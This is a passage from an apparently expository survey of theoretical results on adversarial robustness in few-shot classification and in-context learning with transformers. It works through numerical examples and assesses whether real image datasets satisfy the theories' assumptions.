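Suppose shape alone separates all the base classes, but two parrot species have the same shape and differ only in colour. A backbone that outputs only shape does perfectly on the source tasks, so $E_{src}$ is zero. Its head can only guess between the two parrots, so it is wrong half the time. If a robust colour feature would have separated them perfectly, ρ must be at least 0.5, and more data cannot reduce it. The backbone might instead output colour in a form that a small change to the pixels can disrupt, because none of the source tasks required a robust colour feature.

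Watkins and colleagues summarise an earlier result that holds however the backbone was trained. For a linear head, it bounds the gap between clean and attacked loss by how far the attack moves the features on average. Before choosing a backbone, the inspector could roughly check it by attacking the reference photographs and measuring how far their features move compared with the distances between the features of different species.

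### Learning robustly from clean examples in context

The two-stage theory fits the target head to attacked examples, while most few-shot defences fit it to clean ones. Other theoretical work covers clean examples, but for *in-context learning*, in which a transformer receives the labelled examples and the query as a single input and predicts the query's label without changing its weights. The labelled examples, called demonstrations, serve as the support set, and the attacker can alter only the query.

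Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, analyse a transformer with one layer of linear attention on two-class tasks. In each pretraining task, one strong feature always equals the label, +1 or −1. Every other feature is weak, with a random value between 0 and λ times the label. The choice of strong feature varies between tasks.

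The best weights for this model can be found exactly. After ordinary pretraining, the model adds up all the query's features with equal weight, and the demonstrations affect only the size of the total. After adversarial pretraining, the model weights each feature roughly by how strongly it is associated with the label in the demonstrations.

With 20 features and λ = 0.1, for example, a typical query of class +1 has one feature equal to 1 and 19 that average 0.05. If all features have a weight of 1, the score is 1.95. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 lowers it by 2, which makes it negative, so the query is misclassified. If the first feature has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0.05, the score is about 1.05, and the same attack lowers it by about 0.2.

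The adversarially pretrained model can also handle new tasks with several strong features or some irrelevant ones. But if strong features have a typical size of 160/255 and weak ones 8/255, it becomes vulnerable at roughly 400 weak features per strong one, compared with roughly 20 for the ordinary model. For large enough attacks, the best single-layer model outputs zero for every query.

This robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. For example, if the strong feature agrees with the label only 90% of the time and a suitable number of weak features always agree, the ordinary model classifies every clean query correctly, but the adversarially pretrained model is wrong the 10% of the time that the strong feature is. The adversarially pretrained model also needs more demonstrations. When the strong feature barely predicts the label, the ordinary model's error rate falls exponentially with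 the number of demonstrations $N$, while the adversarially pretrained model's is at least about $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Two further results match experiments on few-shot classifiers. Adversarially perturbing the demonstrations does not make a model with ordinary pretraining robust, just as perturbing the support images barely helped an undefended MAML. Fine-tuning a robust transformer on clean data can also make it vulnerable again, depending on which half of its weights is updated, which is a reason to freeze a robust backbone.

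Kumano and colleagues also tested the two models on pairs of classes from real datasets. On handwritten digits, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy by only one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 21% to 34%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

### Deeper transformers and the best possible classifier

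*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), a follow-up, removes the sharp division between strong and weak features. It draws the two classes of each task from normal distributions centred on opposite points. Each task applies its own random rotation to a shared mean μ and covariance Σ. The attacker may move the query by a limited Euclidean distance.

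If the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, the best robust classifier gives it the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's budget. For clean images, a weak feature can deserve a large weight if it hardly varies. The added τ takes that weight away, because an attacker can easily shift a weak feature.

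Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The weights that maximize clean accuracy are 1 and 10, which give 92% clean accuracy but only 1% accuracy under an attack of length 0.51. For that attack, τ is 1, and the weights that maximize robust accuracy are 0.5 and 0.1. They lower clean accuracy to 85% but raise robust accuracy to 69%.

Kumano proves that a linear transformer adversarially pretrained on $T$ tasks approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks if it is deep enough. With $N$ clean demonstrations, the gap is of order 1/√T + 1/N. The proof requires at least one layer for each distinct variance among the features that carry signal, though two layers came close in a test with ten variances. Ordinary pretraining leaves a gap even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations if there are two or more such variances.

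To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible accuracy, a clean classifier needs one demonstration, while a robust one needs a number proportional to √d. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth, up to a logarithmic factor, for learning from scratch. Pretraining doesn't remove the need for more demonstrations here, probably because each task's random rotation hides which directions matter. Real backbones may need fewer examples, since they can learn features that are useful in many tasks.

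Compared with ordinary pretraining in simulations with 100 features, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy only from 63.5% to 67.8% with ten demonstrations, but from 45.1% to 77.6% with 1,000. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with standard attention on pairs of image classes absent from pretraining, with 50 demonstrations per class. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256 and from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Guessing would score 50% on both. The attacker altered compressed versions of the images, not the pixels, so these figures are weak evidence about robustness to a pixel attack at 8/255.

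### Whether real datasets meet the assumptions

| Result | Main assumption | Real few-shot datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' argument for episodes | Training and test tasks come from similar distributions | Plausible for random splits, doubtful from everyday objects to birds or cars |
| Watkins and colleagues' bound | All tasks share one distribution of images, and the source tasks are diverse enough | The first part is false, and the second is unmeasured |
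| Kumano and colleagues' single-layer result | Features are either strong or weak, and almost all agree with the label | Only partly true of simple image datasets |
| Kumano's deep-transformer result | All tasks are rotations of the same two normal distributions | Unlikely for images |

Watkins and colleagues' bound assumes that all tasks draw their images from the same distribution, and this is its most serious problem for few-shot learning. The assumption would hold if the tasks sorted the same photographs in different ways, such as by species, habitat or age. In a few-shot task, both the images and the labels are new, so the bound does not account for the class mismatch that makes the problem hard.

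Kumano and colleagues checked their assumptions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that features range gradually from strong to weak instead of falling into two groups. They also flipped the sign of any feature that ran against the label, which requires a reliable estimate of each feature's direction. With only five photographs per species, that estimate would often be wrong for weak features.

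Task diversity is difficult to measure because its definition covers every possible backbone. The drop in robust accuracy on birds after training on miniImageNet could be due to everyday objects not teaching all the features that birds require, or to the change in the images. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by training on 20, 50 and 130 bird species, with the same total number of photographs each time, and testing on species left out of all three training sets. If robust accuracy rose with the number of species, the variety of base classes would be the likely cause.
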